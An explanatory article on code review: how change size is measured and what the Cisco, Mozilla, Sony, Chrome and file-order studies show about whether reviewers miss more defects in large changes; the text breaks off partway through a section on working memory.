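# Limits on the Size of Code Changes and the Review of Large Automated Diffs

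## What code review checks and how the size of a change is measured

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before the change enters the shared code. Many companies and open-source projects practise it. Because reviewers have limited time, some organisations limit how much a single change may contain. These limits matter more now that AI systems can write whole changes faster than people can read them. Evaluating a limit means weighing any gains in defects found and understanding of the code against any reduction in the amount of work a team can deliver.

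### From diff to merge

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more. A customer orders goods for exactly 50 euros and has to pay for delivery anyway. A programmer finds the faulty line, which tests whether the total is *greater than* 50, and corrects it in a private copy of the code. The review tool displays the correction as a diff, which shows the lines that the change removes and adds:

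```
-  if order_total > 50:
+  if order_total >= 50:
       delivery_fee = 0
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign the new one. The third line is unchanged and appears only for context. The programmer also writes a sentence explaining the fix and adds a short automatic test, which places a 50-euro order and checks that the fee is zero. All these edits go to review as one change. This is called a pull request on GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, and a changelist at Google.

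Google describes the next steps in a book about its own engineering practice. The author uploads the edits and the description. Automatic checks run first and can send the change back before any colleague looks at it. A reviewer then opens the diff and writes comments beside particular lines. Here the reviewer might ask whether the total includes discount vouchers, which the three lines above don't show. The author answers or uploads a new version of the code, and this exchange may repeat several times. Once satisfied, the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me", and the author can merge it, or add it to the shared code. Google also wants approval from an owner of that part of the code and from someone qualified in the style of the programming language, though in most reviews one person fills all three roles. If the fix later causes problems, another change, called a revert, undoes it.

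### What reviewers hope to find, and what they find

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, asked 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft why they review code. In each group, 44% ranked finding defects first. Improving the code without changing what it does, such as by clarifying names, making the style consistent or removing leftover fragments, was close behind. These improvements serve maintainability, which is how easily someone can understand and change the code years later. Only 8% of the programmers ranked sharing knowledge first, but 16 of the 17 people interviewed mentioned it unprompted. One manager wanted review to produce "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood.

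In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 85% of the research software engineers surveyed agreed that review reduces bugs, and 92% agreed that it makes code more maintainable. Google considers the main benefit of review to be keeping code understandable as the codebase grows, and ranks correctness below that.

Review comments fit the second purpose better than the first. When Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 of them, 29% proposed code improvements and 14% concerned defects. Most of the defects were small logic errors, much like the one in the delivery example. Bacchelli and Bird attribute these results to reviewers' difficulty understanding the change, and programmers rated finding defects as the purpose that needs the most understanding. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a reviewer can often object to a name or a missing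 explanation from the diff itself, while finding a functional defect requires understanding the whole change and how the program behaves.

But comments are an imperfect record, because an author may ignore a comment or fix something that nobody mentioned. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) therefore compared the code that authors submitted with the code that reviewers finally accepted, and classified the differences. The study considered more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code and found only two that reviewed every change: ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules.

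Beller and colleagues sorted over 1,400 edits made during review by whether they changed what the program does. About 75% concerned maintainability and 25% function. The maintainability share ranged from 69% to 81% across their three samples. The largest category, a fifth of the total, was edits to code comments, the notes programmers leave for human readers. The researchers counted ambiguous edits as functional, so the 25% figure is more likely too high than too low.

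Two projects are weak evidence for a general rule, and independent raters agreed only moderately on some of the classifications, but an earlier study of industrial and student code found the same ratio. Between 10% and 22% of the edits answered no written comment, so a count of comments would miss them. The ConQAT developers said these edits were almost always the author's own idea. They occurred only where a reviewer had also prompted at least one edit. Being questioned about one thing may lead authors to recheck the rest.

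### The 15% figure and the reply to it

In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Microsoft engineers Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) reported that only about 15% of review comments indicate a possible defect, while at least half concern maintainability. They weighed this against the time developers spent reviewing other people's changes, about six hours a week, and the median wait for all of a change's approvals, about 24 hours. They concluded that companies should apply review more selectively.

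The well-known 15% figure comes from a small sample. In slides for the talk *Bridging Gaps between Research and Industry in Software Engineering*, Czerwonka credits it to *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015). In that study, seven Microsoft developers sorted 145 comments they had received on their own changes, so 15% is about 22 comments. Still, Bacchelli and Bird found a similar 14% in their larger sample, so the figure is probably about right for Microsoft at the time.

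Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* argues that the share of review comments that concern defects tells us nothing about the share of defects that review catches. It draws a comparison with smoking, which causes more than 80% of lung cancers even though about 15% of smokers get the disease. Similarly, a reviewer who finds every defect in a change but also makes many comments about naming will have a low percentage of defect comments.

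Microsoft's own data support the objection. Bosu and colleagues counted about 1.5 million comments on 190,050 reviews in five large projects, or nearly eight per review. If 15% of the comments pointed to a possible defect, there was more than one such comment per review on average. That is hard to reconcile with the title of the Czerwonka paper, even allowing that some of these comments were mistaken and that few of the defects were serious enough to block a change.

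Automated reviewers give another reason not to judge review by its mix of comments, since a high share of comments about defects can simply mean many false alarms. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied CodeRabbit, an AI tool that comments on pull requests and focuses more on function than on maintainability. Among the 31,073 comments that developers answered, they rejected 56.3%, and they dismissed more than a third of the comments on function as invalid. Developers answered fewer than one comment in ten, so these figures may not reflect their views of the rest.

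### Three ways to score a review

The argument over the 15% lacks the detection rate, which is the share of the defects in a change that review finds. People often use two other measures instead: defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines, and defects per hour, the number found divided by the time spent on review. Three hypothetical reviews show how much these measures can diverge.

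| Review | Lines | Defects present | Defects found | Hours | Detection rate | Defects found per 1,000 lines | Defects found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 30 | 6 |
| B | 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 1.5 | 30% | 15 | 10 |
| C | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 1.5 | 90% | 9 | 6 |

The reviewer in B has the best hourly score but misses 35 defects. The reviewer in C misses only one, yet has the lowest density of the three because the code had few defects to begin with. So a fall in density as changes get larger could mean that reviewers are missing more defects or that large changes contain fewer defects per line. The much-cited study of code review at Cisco, the maker of network equipment, relied on density, so its results are open to both explanations.

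A post on Entropic Thoughts defends review partly on the grounds that a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of the day's reviewing, provided they cover fewer than about 50 lines in that time. This is a good argument that review is worth a programmer's time, but it does not show how many defects the reviewer missed. The post also cites an estimate that review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time. That is closer to a detection rate, but a single average cannot show whether the rate drops as changes grow, and the case for a size limit depends heavily on whether it does.

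Detection rates are scarce because nobody knows how many defects real code contains. Some researchers therefore plant defects in code before it is reviewed. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) defines effectiveness as the share of seeded defects that reviewers find, and treats time spent and false alarms as separate results. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs into which the researchers had injected typical problems. This method provides a known total for calculating detection rates, but the defects are artificial and no colleague is waiting for the review.

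### Lines, files and ideas

Size has no single definition either. The most common measure is the number of lines added plus the number removed, so the corrected line in the delivery example counts as two. Line counts are convenient for a rule because a tool can compute them instantly, but they don't measure how hard each line is to read.

The second measure is the number of files changed. A change that touches many files usually touches many parts of a program, and the reviewer has to know something about each. In ConQAT, Beller and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.33) between the number of files altered and the amount of text altered. Both predicted how many edits a task would need during review, with each extra file adding about 5%, other things being equal. The reviewer's identity made no measurable difference to the number of edits.

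At Microsoft, Bosu and colleagues found that the proportion of useful comments falls as the number of files in a change rises, and Czerwonka and colleagues wrote that the decline becomes noticeable at about 20 files. According to Czerwonka's slides, the total number of useful comments rises until a change reaches 25 to 30 files, stays level until 55 to 65, and then drops. A change of 60 files therefore gets roughly as many useful comments as one of 30, or about half as many per file. Reviewers may be tiring, or the additional files may be repetitive and need fewer comments.

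The third measure is the number of separate ideas in a change. It best matches the reviewer's effort, but no tool counts it reliably. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, asks contributors to make only one type of change at a time. In particular, it asks them to separate refactoring, which rearranges code without altering its behaviour, from changes in behaviour. A reviewer who knows that code has only moved can check it quickly.

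Line count most overstates the number of ideas in a change when the change is mechanical, such as renaming a function. If a tool replaces the name `get_user` with `find_customer` in 500 places, the diff shows 500 lines removed and 500 added, 1,000 in all, but contains one idea. After the first few replacements, the reviewer knows what the others should look like and can scan for anything that breaks the pattern. In many programming languages, an automatic check will also catch any remaining uses of the old name. Public Object's *Code Changes Should Be Small or Mechanical* (2023) accepts mechanical changes of hundreds of lines, because each edit visibly serves the stated goal, but recommends keeping other changes below about 100 lines and never mixing them with mechanical ones.

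Suppose a bank's software protects all accounts with a single lock, so only one transfer can run at a time. To speed up transfers, a programmer writes a 40-line change that gives each account its own lock. A transfer now locks the paying account first and the receiving account second. Each line looks reasonable, but if Ann pays Ben at the same moment that Ben pays Ann, the first transfer can lock Ann's account and wait for Ben's while the second locks Ben's and waits for Ann's. Neither ever finishes, which programmers call a deadlock. There may also be a second fault that the diff does not show. A routine elsewhere in the program that adds up all the balances may rely on the old lock to keep money from moving while it counts.

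Testing may not reveal either problem, since both depend on timing. Google's guide for reviewers, in a copy published by Advinans, says that such faults are very hard to detect by running the code and that both author and reviewer need to think them through. Duffy (2008), writing about reviews of this kind of code, describes marking every piece of data as private or shared and then carefully rechecking everything shared, because a change can easily violate an assumption that nothing in the program checks. Forty lines of locking code can take longer to review than the thousand-line rename, but a limit of, say, 200 lines would block only the rename.

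### What a limit trades

Even a crude size limit may be worth having. Google says that reviewers get to small changes sooner, that a bug is easier to trace when few lines could have caused it, and that reverting a small change disturbs less of the work others have since built on it. It also acknowledges that a series of small changes can be harder to understand as part of a larger plan, and that the techniques for managing such a series add overhead. A feature split into five changes, each of which must wait for the one before, would also spend five days in review at the Microsoft median of 24 hours per approval.

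How much of this a team should accept depends on how steeply the detection rate falls with size, and on whether the pieces stay separate once people start work on them. In ConQAT, the pieces often did not stay separate. Beller and colleagues found that the tasks with more than 30 review edits were made up of related tasks that had started out small and separate, although they had expected oversized tasks that should have been split. Developers had combined the smaller tasks during the work, partly because they altered the same files and ConQAT's process reviewed whole files.

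## The Cisco study and whether reviewers miss more in large changes

Much of the advice to keep changes below 200 or 400 lines comes from one study at Cisco, which SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, finished in May 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers working on MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing system, carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. In CM Crossroads, SmartBear called the study the largest case study of code review ever published. The results show how many defects reviewers found, but people often cite them as evidence of how many defects reviewers missed.

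### How SmartBear ran the study

The developers used SmartBear's own product, Code Collaborator, which kept changes out of the shared code until colleagues had reviewed them. Reviewers could comment and log defects, and a review ended only when all of them agreed that no defects remained. The tool recorded the number of lines, the hours spent and the defects logged. SmartBear's white paper *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* adds that the rules banned in-person review meetings.

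SmartBear had an obvious interest in the outcome. Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, expected a sales pitch but was reassured by how carefully the data had been selected. MacIver (2016), in *Review of a book that reviews (code) reviewing*, similarly concluded that the book in which SmartBear published the results offers more data than most advice on programming, although its writers have an agenda and many of the studies they cite are small. The study had no control group, which weakens SmartBear's claim that quick reviews with its tool find as many defects as formal inspection meetings. This matters less for the question of size, because that analysis compares large and small reviews by the same team.

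The Cisco reviews averaged 1,280 lines (3.2 million lines across 2,500 reviews), more than three times the maximum that SmartBear went on to recommend. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) lists median change sizes of 24 lines at Google, 44 for Android, 78 for Chrome and 263 at the telecoms company Lucent. A few enormous changes can pull an average far above the median, so the typical Cisco review may have been much smaller than 1,280 lines.

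Other teams may also count lines differently from the Cisco study. Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, told Dr. Dobb's that for code review the company prefers to count every line in a file, including comments and blank lines. MacIver couldn't tell whether the recommended 200 lines meant lines added or the length of the whole diff. A team that copies the number into an automatic rule has to guess which lines to count.

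### What SmartBear counted as a defect

Developers had not logged defects reliably in the tool. According to Conley, SmartBear therefore picked 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random and read the discussion in each. It defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review.

This definition covers far more than bugs. A clearer name or a better comment counts if a reviewer asked for it. Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines. If about a quarter of those concerned function, as Beller and colleagues found in their own study, only about 8 were faults in the program's behaviour.

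Reviewers found no defects in 61% of the sampled reviews. The defects therefore come from about 117 reviews, whose densities ranged fairly evenly from 10 to 130 defects per 1,000 lines. That is a small and widely varying sample from which to derive a precise threshold.

The accounts also leave some doubt about which reviews were sampled. In CM Crossroads, SmartBear describes a random sample of 300 reviews in which the author had annotated the code before review. Only about 15% of all reviews, or about 375, had such notes. Conley reports that the density in annotated reviews never exceeded 30 defects per 1,000 lines, so a sample of them could not have averaged 32. SmartBear probably drew two samples of 300 for different purposes.

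### Where the 200 lines and the 60 minutes come from

SmartBear plotted each review's defect density against its size. Density was often several times the average below 200 lines, fell steeply above 200, and was almost zero after 400, according to a caption in the white paper. SmartBear concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. The text of the same white paper says the drop occurs at 300 lines, which suggests that the chart showed no clear cutoff.

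A second chart compared defect density with reading speed. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average, while defect density was below average in 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour. SmartBear recommended staying under 300 to 500 lines an hour.

The time limit partly follows from the other two. In CM Crossroads, SmartBear reasons that if reviewers should cover no more than 400 lines at once, and no more than 400 lines an hour, they should not review for more than an hour. It adds that concentration is generally known to decline after 60 to 90 minutes. Conley also mentions a sharp drop after about an hour in his summary, so the limit may also be based on Cisco data.

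*Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010), a collection on evidence about programming, credits a well-known graph of this decline to different work, published by Dunsmore and colleagues in 2000. The chapter with the graph, O'Reilly's *A Developer Does a Little Code Review*, gives the same pace as Entropic Thoughts, about one defect every ten minutes, and describes a sudden drop at roughly 60 minutes. MacIver suspects that this is the real origin of the 200-line limit, since most people may be unable to review much more than 200 lines in an hour. The line limit would then stand in for a time limit, using a unit that a tool can count.

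### The claim that review finds 70 to 90% of defects

The white paper also claims that a review of 200 to 400 lines, spread over 60 to 90 minutes, will find 70 to 90% of the defects. A later web page, SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review*, repeats the claim directly after citing Cisco, so readers can easily mistake the figure for a result of the study.

The Cisco data cannot have produced a detection rate, because SmartBear counted only the defects that came up in reviewers' discussions. Nobody had planted a known number of defects in the code, and none of SmartBear's accounts describes tracing later bugs back to the reviews that missed them. The results listed in CM Crossroads don't include a detection rate.

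The figure may still be achievable in a careful review, but other experience suggests a lower one. In *peer review spreadsheet* (2013), a teacher describes giving students a form for recording their reviews. The share of defects the students found through review rose from about 10% to about 50%, which the teacher considers about right. The teacher does not claim academic rigour, and the percentages may leave out defects that nobody found.

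A more recent statistic can be misread in the same way. *Modern Code Review*, an online textbook by Duerschmid, presents 400 lines as an established limit and supports it with research by Mariotto and colleagues on 212,687 pull requests in 82 open-source projects. According to the textbook, 66 to 75% of all detected defects were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. That is a share of the defects detected, not the rate at which reviewers detected them. If pull requests of that size also contained 70% of the defects present, their reviewers caught about the same proportion of defects as reviewers of other pull requests.

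### Why density can fall when reviewers read just as well

SmartBear interpreted the falling defect density as a sign that reviewers become less effective as they have more code to read. It suggested that each file gets less attention because nobody wants to spend weeks on a review. That explanation is about time, and it has different consequences from one about size.

Suppose code contains 50 defects per 1,000 lines, and a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour and catches 60% of the defects in the lines they read. A 200-line change contains 10 defects, and the reviewer reads it in half an hour and finds 6. A 1,600-line change contains 80 defects and would take four hours to read, but the reviewer stops after one. They have read 400 lines containing 20 defects and found 12. This is only 15% of the defects in the change, even though the reviewer still caught 60% of those in the lines they read.

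With four hours, the reviewer would find 48 of the 80 defects, which is 60% again. The table lists two other ways a reviewer could find only 12 defects in 1,600 lines.

| Hypothetical review | Lines | Defects present | Hours | Defects found | Detection rate | Found per 1,000 lines | Found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 200 | 10 | 0.5 | 6 | 60% | 30 | 12 |
| Large change, reviewer stops early | 1,600 | 80 | 1 | 12 | 15% | 7.5 | 12 |
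| Large change, reviewer reads it all | 1,600 | 80 | 4 | 48 | 60% | 30 | 12 |
| Large change, reviewer reads it all but loses track | 1,600 | 80 | 4 | 12 | 15% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Large change with cleaner code | 1,600 | 20 | 4 | 12 | 60% | 7.5 | 3 |

Three of the large changes have a density of 7.5, but they call for different remedies. In one, the reviewer stops early and needs more time. In another, the reviewer loses track and needs a smaller change, because more hours of reading won't help. The third, perhaps a mechanical rename, has cleaner code and needs no remedy.

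Reviewers may lose track of a large change because they have to remember more of it at once, and the faults may lie in how distant parts interact. Duerschmid describes research in which reviewers mostly read changes of under 175 lines from beginning to end, but divided very large ones into chunks or looked first for the most important part. Some of these strategies may lead them to overlook connections between parts. The Cisco density chart can't separate this effect from the others.

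Dividing by lines of code also exaggerates the slope. One defect gives a density of 50 per 1,000 lines in a 20-line change, but only 1 in a 1,000-line change. Any small review that finds a defect therefore lands high on the chart, even if a second reviewer would have found nothing more in either the small change or the large one.

Defects per hour could help distinguish the explanations, since in the table the rate stays at 12 when the reviewer runs out of time and drops to 3 in the other two cases. Conley reports that the rate at Cisco was constant whatever the size of the review, and SmartBear tells readers to expect about 15 defects an hour. A constant rate would support the time explanation, but the evidence for one is that 94% of reviews had fewer than 20 defects an hour, and a review that found nothing would also meet that condition.

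The Cisco results are also hard to reconcile with each other. Density equals defects per hour divided by lines per hour, so a reviewer who finds 15 defects and reads 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per 1,000 lines. Conley says that reading speed showed no clear relationship to the size of the review. If neither speed nor defects per hour changed with size, density should not have changed much either, yet it fell steeply. Reading speeds varied so widely, even between people reviewing the same code, that a relationship between speed and size may have been hidden. Without the figures for individual reviews, nobody can tell which of the three results does not hold.

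### Two readings of the same low number

SmartBear found that reviewers usually reported no defects when authors had explained their changes in advance. It considered two interpretations of this result. Authors might have noticed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or reviewers might have followed the notes and stopped thinking for themselves. After reading 300 of these reviews, SmartBear chose the first interpretation because reviewers often argued with the notes or raised questions about other parts of the code.

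SmartBear therefore interpreted a low defect density as a good sign in annotated reviews but a bad sign in large ones. It looked for evidence before deciding about the annotations, but Conley remained sceptical and wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines, which the study does not report. SmartBear's published summaries describe no similar check on whether the code in large reviews simply had fewer defects per line.

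A third reading draws on Cohen's interview with Dr. Dobb's, where he recommends using defect density to find risky code, since a file with many defects per line is probably complex or important to the rest of the program. He also warns that managers give such code to their best people, and that reviewers then take extra care and call out every little thing. If small changes at Cisco were more often delicate fixes to risky code, their defect density would have been high for reasons unrelated to the limits of attention.

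### Reading speed

The evidence on review speed fits the time explanation better than a rule about size, though the recommended speeds vary. SmartBear allows up to 500 lines an hour, while researchers who later studied Chrome classed anything above 200 as rushed. Duerschmid cites Kemerer and Paulk (2009) for the claim that reviewers who exceed 200 to 500 lines an hour miss architectural details. *A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, by Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, cites the same work for the finding that quality improved when an inspection process covered all design and code changes. Both results concern how much attention the code gets, and a team can give that attention to a change of any length.

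Cisco's chart of review speed against defect density overstates how much a reviewer would gain by deliberately slowing down. Finding a defect takes time, because the reviewer has to work out what is wrong, write it down and often discuss it with the author. Reviews that find many defects are therefore slower, which must account for some of the link between slow reading and high defect density. More data of the same kind would not correct this.

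### Missed bugs at Mozilla

Researchers can find out what reviewers missed by looking at the bugs that surfaced later. *Investigating Code Review Quality*, by Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, does this for Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. The researchers matched each change from a year of changes in 2013 with its review, which gave them 28,127 reviews of 27,270 changes.

To find the change that introduced a bug, the researchers took the lines that its fix removed and looked up which earlier change had last touched them. They blamed that change unless it had entered the code after someone reported the bug. By this method, reviewers had approved a change containing at least one bug in 54% of reviews.

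The true share is probably lower. Mozilla's tracker includes feature requests as well as bug reports, and the researchers had to treat every entry as a bug. They also checked the results for 100 changes by hand and found that in 9% of the cases where a change was blamed for a bug, the only basis was formatting, comments or blank lines. Large changes contain more lines, so they are more likely to be wrongly blamed in this way.

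Larger changes were more likely to contain a missed bug, both in the full data set and in each of the three modules the researchers examined separately. The link remained after they controlled for the number of files, the reviewer's experience and other factors. Their models used the logarithm of the line count, with coefficients between 0.098 and 0.117. If this was the natural logarithm, as is usual, doubling a change's length raised the probability of a missed bug by seven or eight percentage points. Changes that touched more files were also riskier.

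This is good evidence that a large change is more likely to let a bug through, but not that reviewers catch a smaller share of its defects. In the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 60% of defects will miss 4 of the 10 in a 200-line change. In a 20-line change, which contains one defect on average, the same reviewer will usually miss none. The outcome measured at Mozilla was whether any bug got through, so longer changes will do worse even if reviewers read every line equally well.

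The increase at Mozilla was smaller than one would expect from a constant detection rate. Suppose a change has a 54% chance of containing a missed bug, and a change twice as long is like two such changes. The chance that both halves are clean is 0.46 times 0.46, or 21%, so the chance of a missed bug should rise to 79%. That is an increase of 25 points, while the increase at Mozilla was seven or eight. This gives no sign that missed bugs increase faster than the number of lines. It also doesn't mean that reviewers do better on large changes, because the models held the number of files fixed and long changes differ from short ones in other ways.

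Kononenko and colleagues also removed the largest 5% of changes, those over 650 lines, to exclude imported libraries and mass reorganisations. The study therefore leaves out the changes that worry people most. The median change was only 34 lines, so the results mostly compare small changes with medium ones. Size was also one influence among many, and the models explained only 12 to 17% of the variation in whether a review missed a bug.

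Reviewers with more requests waiting were also more likely to miss bugs, while experienced reviewers were less likely to. A long queue leaves less time for each change but does not make any single change harder to understand, so the workload result would be expected if reviewers lack time.

In other data, the rate of later bugs does not consistently rise or fall with the size of a change. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) grouped pull requests by the number of files they changed. The bug rate was above 60% for two or three files, 35% for ten files and above 59% for more than 20. The overall association was weak, at 0.095 on a scale where 1 is a perfect association. Neither tired reviewers nor a constant detection rate would make the smallest pull requests the riskiest. A more likely explanation is that three-file and ten-file changes involve different kinds of work, and some kinds are riskier at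 any size.

### Sony Mobile and Chrome

If rushed or careless review lets many defects through, poorly reviewed parts of a program should have more defects after release. Shimagaki and colleagues looked for this pattern in the software of a Sony smartphone, which had about 20,000 changes by roughly 1,000 authors. They divided the software into components and checked which had at least one defect after release.

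Most measures of review did not help to predict defects, including the share of changes reviewed, the time a change spent in review, the number of hasty reviews and the length of the discussion. Components had fewer defects when Sony's own staff had written more of the code and when authors had reworked their changes more during review. They had more defects when authors had often been the only ones to test their own changes.

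Interviews suggested why the measures failed. Reviewers handled urgent fixes first, so a small change could wait a long time because it was unimportant. Some teams discussed code in meetings, where they could speak Japanese and the review tool recorded nothing. The finding is therefore partly a result of measuring the time between upload and approval, which is a poor proxy for time spent reading.

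At Sony, components with more changed lines had *fewer* defects, which seems to contradict Mozilla's result on size. The researchers suspected that many of those lines were new features in well-understood code written in-house. When they counted only the lines changed in defect fixes, components with more changed lines had more defects, as at Mozilla. These totals cover a whole component over a release, so 10,000 changed lines might have come from 500 small changes or five huge ones. The study therefore cannot show whether large changes are harder to review.

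McIntosh and colleagues reported that components of several open-source projects had more defects after release when review was thin. In *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with the data for one of those projects, Qt, a toolkit for building applications. They then applied the same method to Chrome.

The study did not confirm a link between review measures and defects after release. The effect of each measure changed from release to release and depended on which of several overlapping measures the researchers kept in the model. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. Earlier defects and the amount of changed code were reliable predictors on both projects. The review measures included the number of rushed reviews, those faster than 200 lines an hour, so the study also did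 not confirm that fast reading leads to more defects after release.

Krutauz and colleagues next mapped the relationships among all the measures and found no direct path from review to defects. For example, changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with a history of defects, and that history predicted further defects. McIntosh discussed the findings with them and agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

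The Sony and Chrome results rule out any confident claim that faster or thinner review has been shown to cause more defects after release, but they don't show that review does nothing. Teams may give their riskiest code the most careful review, and the extra risk and extra care could then cancel out in the statistics. Analyzing whole components also averages good and bad reviews together, while Mozilla's researchers could examine each change.

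### How much of the claim is established

The best-supported part of the claim is that reviewers are more likely to miss at least one bug in a large change than in a small one. Mozilla's data show this for changes of up to 650 lines, though it would be true even if reviewers never tired. The evidence that reviewers find fewer defects per line in large changes is fair, but it comes mainly from one vendor's study, which defined defects broadly.

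The most important claim for a size limit is that reviewers catch a smaller share of the defects as a change grows. It is plausible, and many programmers would say it matches their experience. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes one who said they can't review more than 50 lines well. It also cites dos Santos and Nunes (2017), who found that larger changes did worse on every outcome they took as a sign of effective review. But none of the observational studies here measured the share of defects caught, and none establishes a threshold at 200 or 400 lines. Testing the claim and finding a threshold would take an experiment with a known number of defects, in which reviewers get as much time per line for large changes as for small ones. Baum and colleagues ran an experiment mainly on the order in which reviewers see the parts of a change, and reported that review was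 more effective for smaller changes.

Until there is better evidence, lack of time is the safer explanation, and it limits how much a team can expect a size rule to help. Suppose the team in the example splits its 1,600-line change into eight changes of 200 lines. If reviewers spend half an hour on each, they will find 48 of the 80 defects, but the review will take four hours instead of one. If they still have only an hour, they will read two of the changes, approve the other six unread and find the same 12 defects as before.

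## Experiments on the order in which files are shown to reviewers

When a reviewer runs out of time or concentration partway through a large change, the files at the end of the list get the least attention. GitHub and Gerrit, another common review tool, sort that list alphabetically by file path. The file `accounts.py` therefore appears near the top and `withdrawals.py` near the bottom, regardless of which matters more.

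Reviewers don't have to read files in the order the review tool lists them, but many do. For *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli logged 292 reviews at a company with about 20 developers. In 53% of the reviews, the reviewer started with the first file listed, and 37% of later moves between files went to the next one on the list.

### Comments thin out down the list

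In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub. About one in eight had review comments. Among those with two to ten files, files near the top drew more comments than files near the bottom. The correlation was −0.20, and weakened to −0.15 when the researchers looked only at the first version of each change.

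Other factors also vary with a file's position. Test files, for instance, often come last in alphabetical order, and reviewers comment on them less regardless of position. Fregnan and colleagues therefore controlled for whether a file was a test, how many lines the author had added and deleted, and how many people commented. They left out bots and counted only the first comment in each discussion, so that one long argument could not inflate a file's total. With these controls, later files still received fewer comments.

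The Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) reanalyzes the same data and estimates that, in pull requests with fewer than ten files, each file gets about 16% fewer comments than the one before it. At that rate, the fifth file gets about half as many comments as the first, and the ninth about a quarter. The model explained 36% of the variation, so these figures are rough.

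The pattern also appears in commercial software. Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, studied 9,475 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a programming tool that their employer, JetBrains, makes. The average change touched about 15 files, and reviewers commented on fewer than two of them. The correlation between a file's position and comments was weaker, at −0.12.

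A reviewer may read a file closely and have nothing to say, so fewer comments don't necessarily mean less attention. A project's most debatable code may also happen to be in folders that come early in the alphabet. Researchers have to place the same defect at different positions in the file order to find out whether position itself matters.

### Moving a defect from the first file to the last

Fregnan and colleagues asked 106 participants, mostly software developers, to review five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained one defect, which the researchers did not tell participants about. They randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions, with the first and last files swapped between them, and renamed the files so that the list looked alphabetical in both.

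One defect closely resembled the free-delivery mistake described earlier. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code tested for levels *greater than* 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. The other defect was a missing `break`, the instruction that stops a program from continuing into the next of several options. Without it, the program calculated the shipping cost for the UK and then doubled it.

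| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount at level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount defect was statistically significant. It remained after the researchers controlled for experience, time spent and interruptions. Participants also had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.1 minutes for the last.

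The widely repeated figure of 64% comes from the discount result and refers to odds. When the file came first, 34 people found the defect and 22 missed it, so the odds of finding it were 1.55. When the file came last, 18 found it and 32 missed it, so the odds were 0.56, which is 64% lower. The chance of finding the defect fell by about 41%, from 61% to 36%. *Does Order Matter?* misquotes the result by stating that bugs in the first file are 64% more likely to be detected, and omits that the result held for only one of the two defects.

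Fregnan and colleagues suggest that being in the last file reduced detection of the discount defect more because finding it means comparing the documentation with the code, whereas a missing `break` is a familiar pattern. That is plausible, but the experiment was too small to establish it. Reviewers found both defects less often in the last file, and the difference between the two effects could easily be chance. The Shape of Code analysed the two defects together and found no significant difference between them. In that analysis, putting a defect in the first file improved detection about as much as three years of Java experience did, yet the model explained almost none of the variation in which reviewers found which defects.

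For the discount defect, 73% of participants rejected the idea that position had affected them. Developers seem more concerned about position in general. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Breaking the Alphabet*, surveyed 1,355 developers and found that 64% worried that alphabetical order might make them miss bugs, while only 10% considered it the best order.

The evidence that a file's position leads to more bugs in real projects is much weaker. *Does Order Matter?* examined files in 330,343 pull requests and checked whether the next pull request to change the same file was a bug fix. It was for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth, and the overall correlation was only 0.02. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so even this small difference may partly reflect the size of the pull request. The next fix to a file may also be unrelated to the earlier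 review.

### Defects that span two files

Some defects, which researchers call delocalized, cannot be seen in any single piece of code. For example, one file might define a routine that moves a column in a table and takes the old position first and the new position second, while another file calls the routine with the new position first. Each file looks correct alone, so the reviewer can find the mistake only by remembering one file while reading the other.

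*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, reports an experiment in which 50 developers, nearly all professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor. The researchers had planted extra defects in the changes. Afterwards, 45 of the developers took a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The test required them to remember a series of letters while solving sums.

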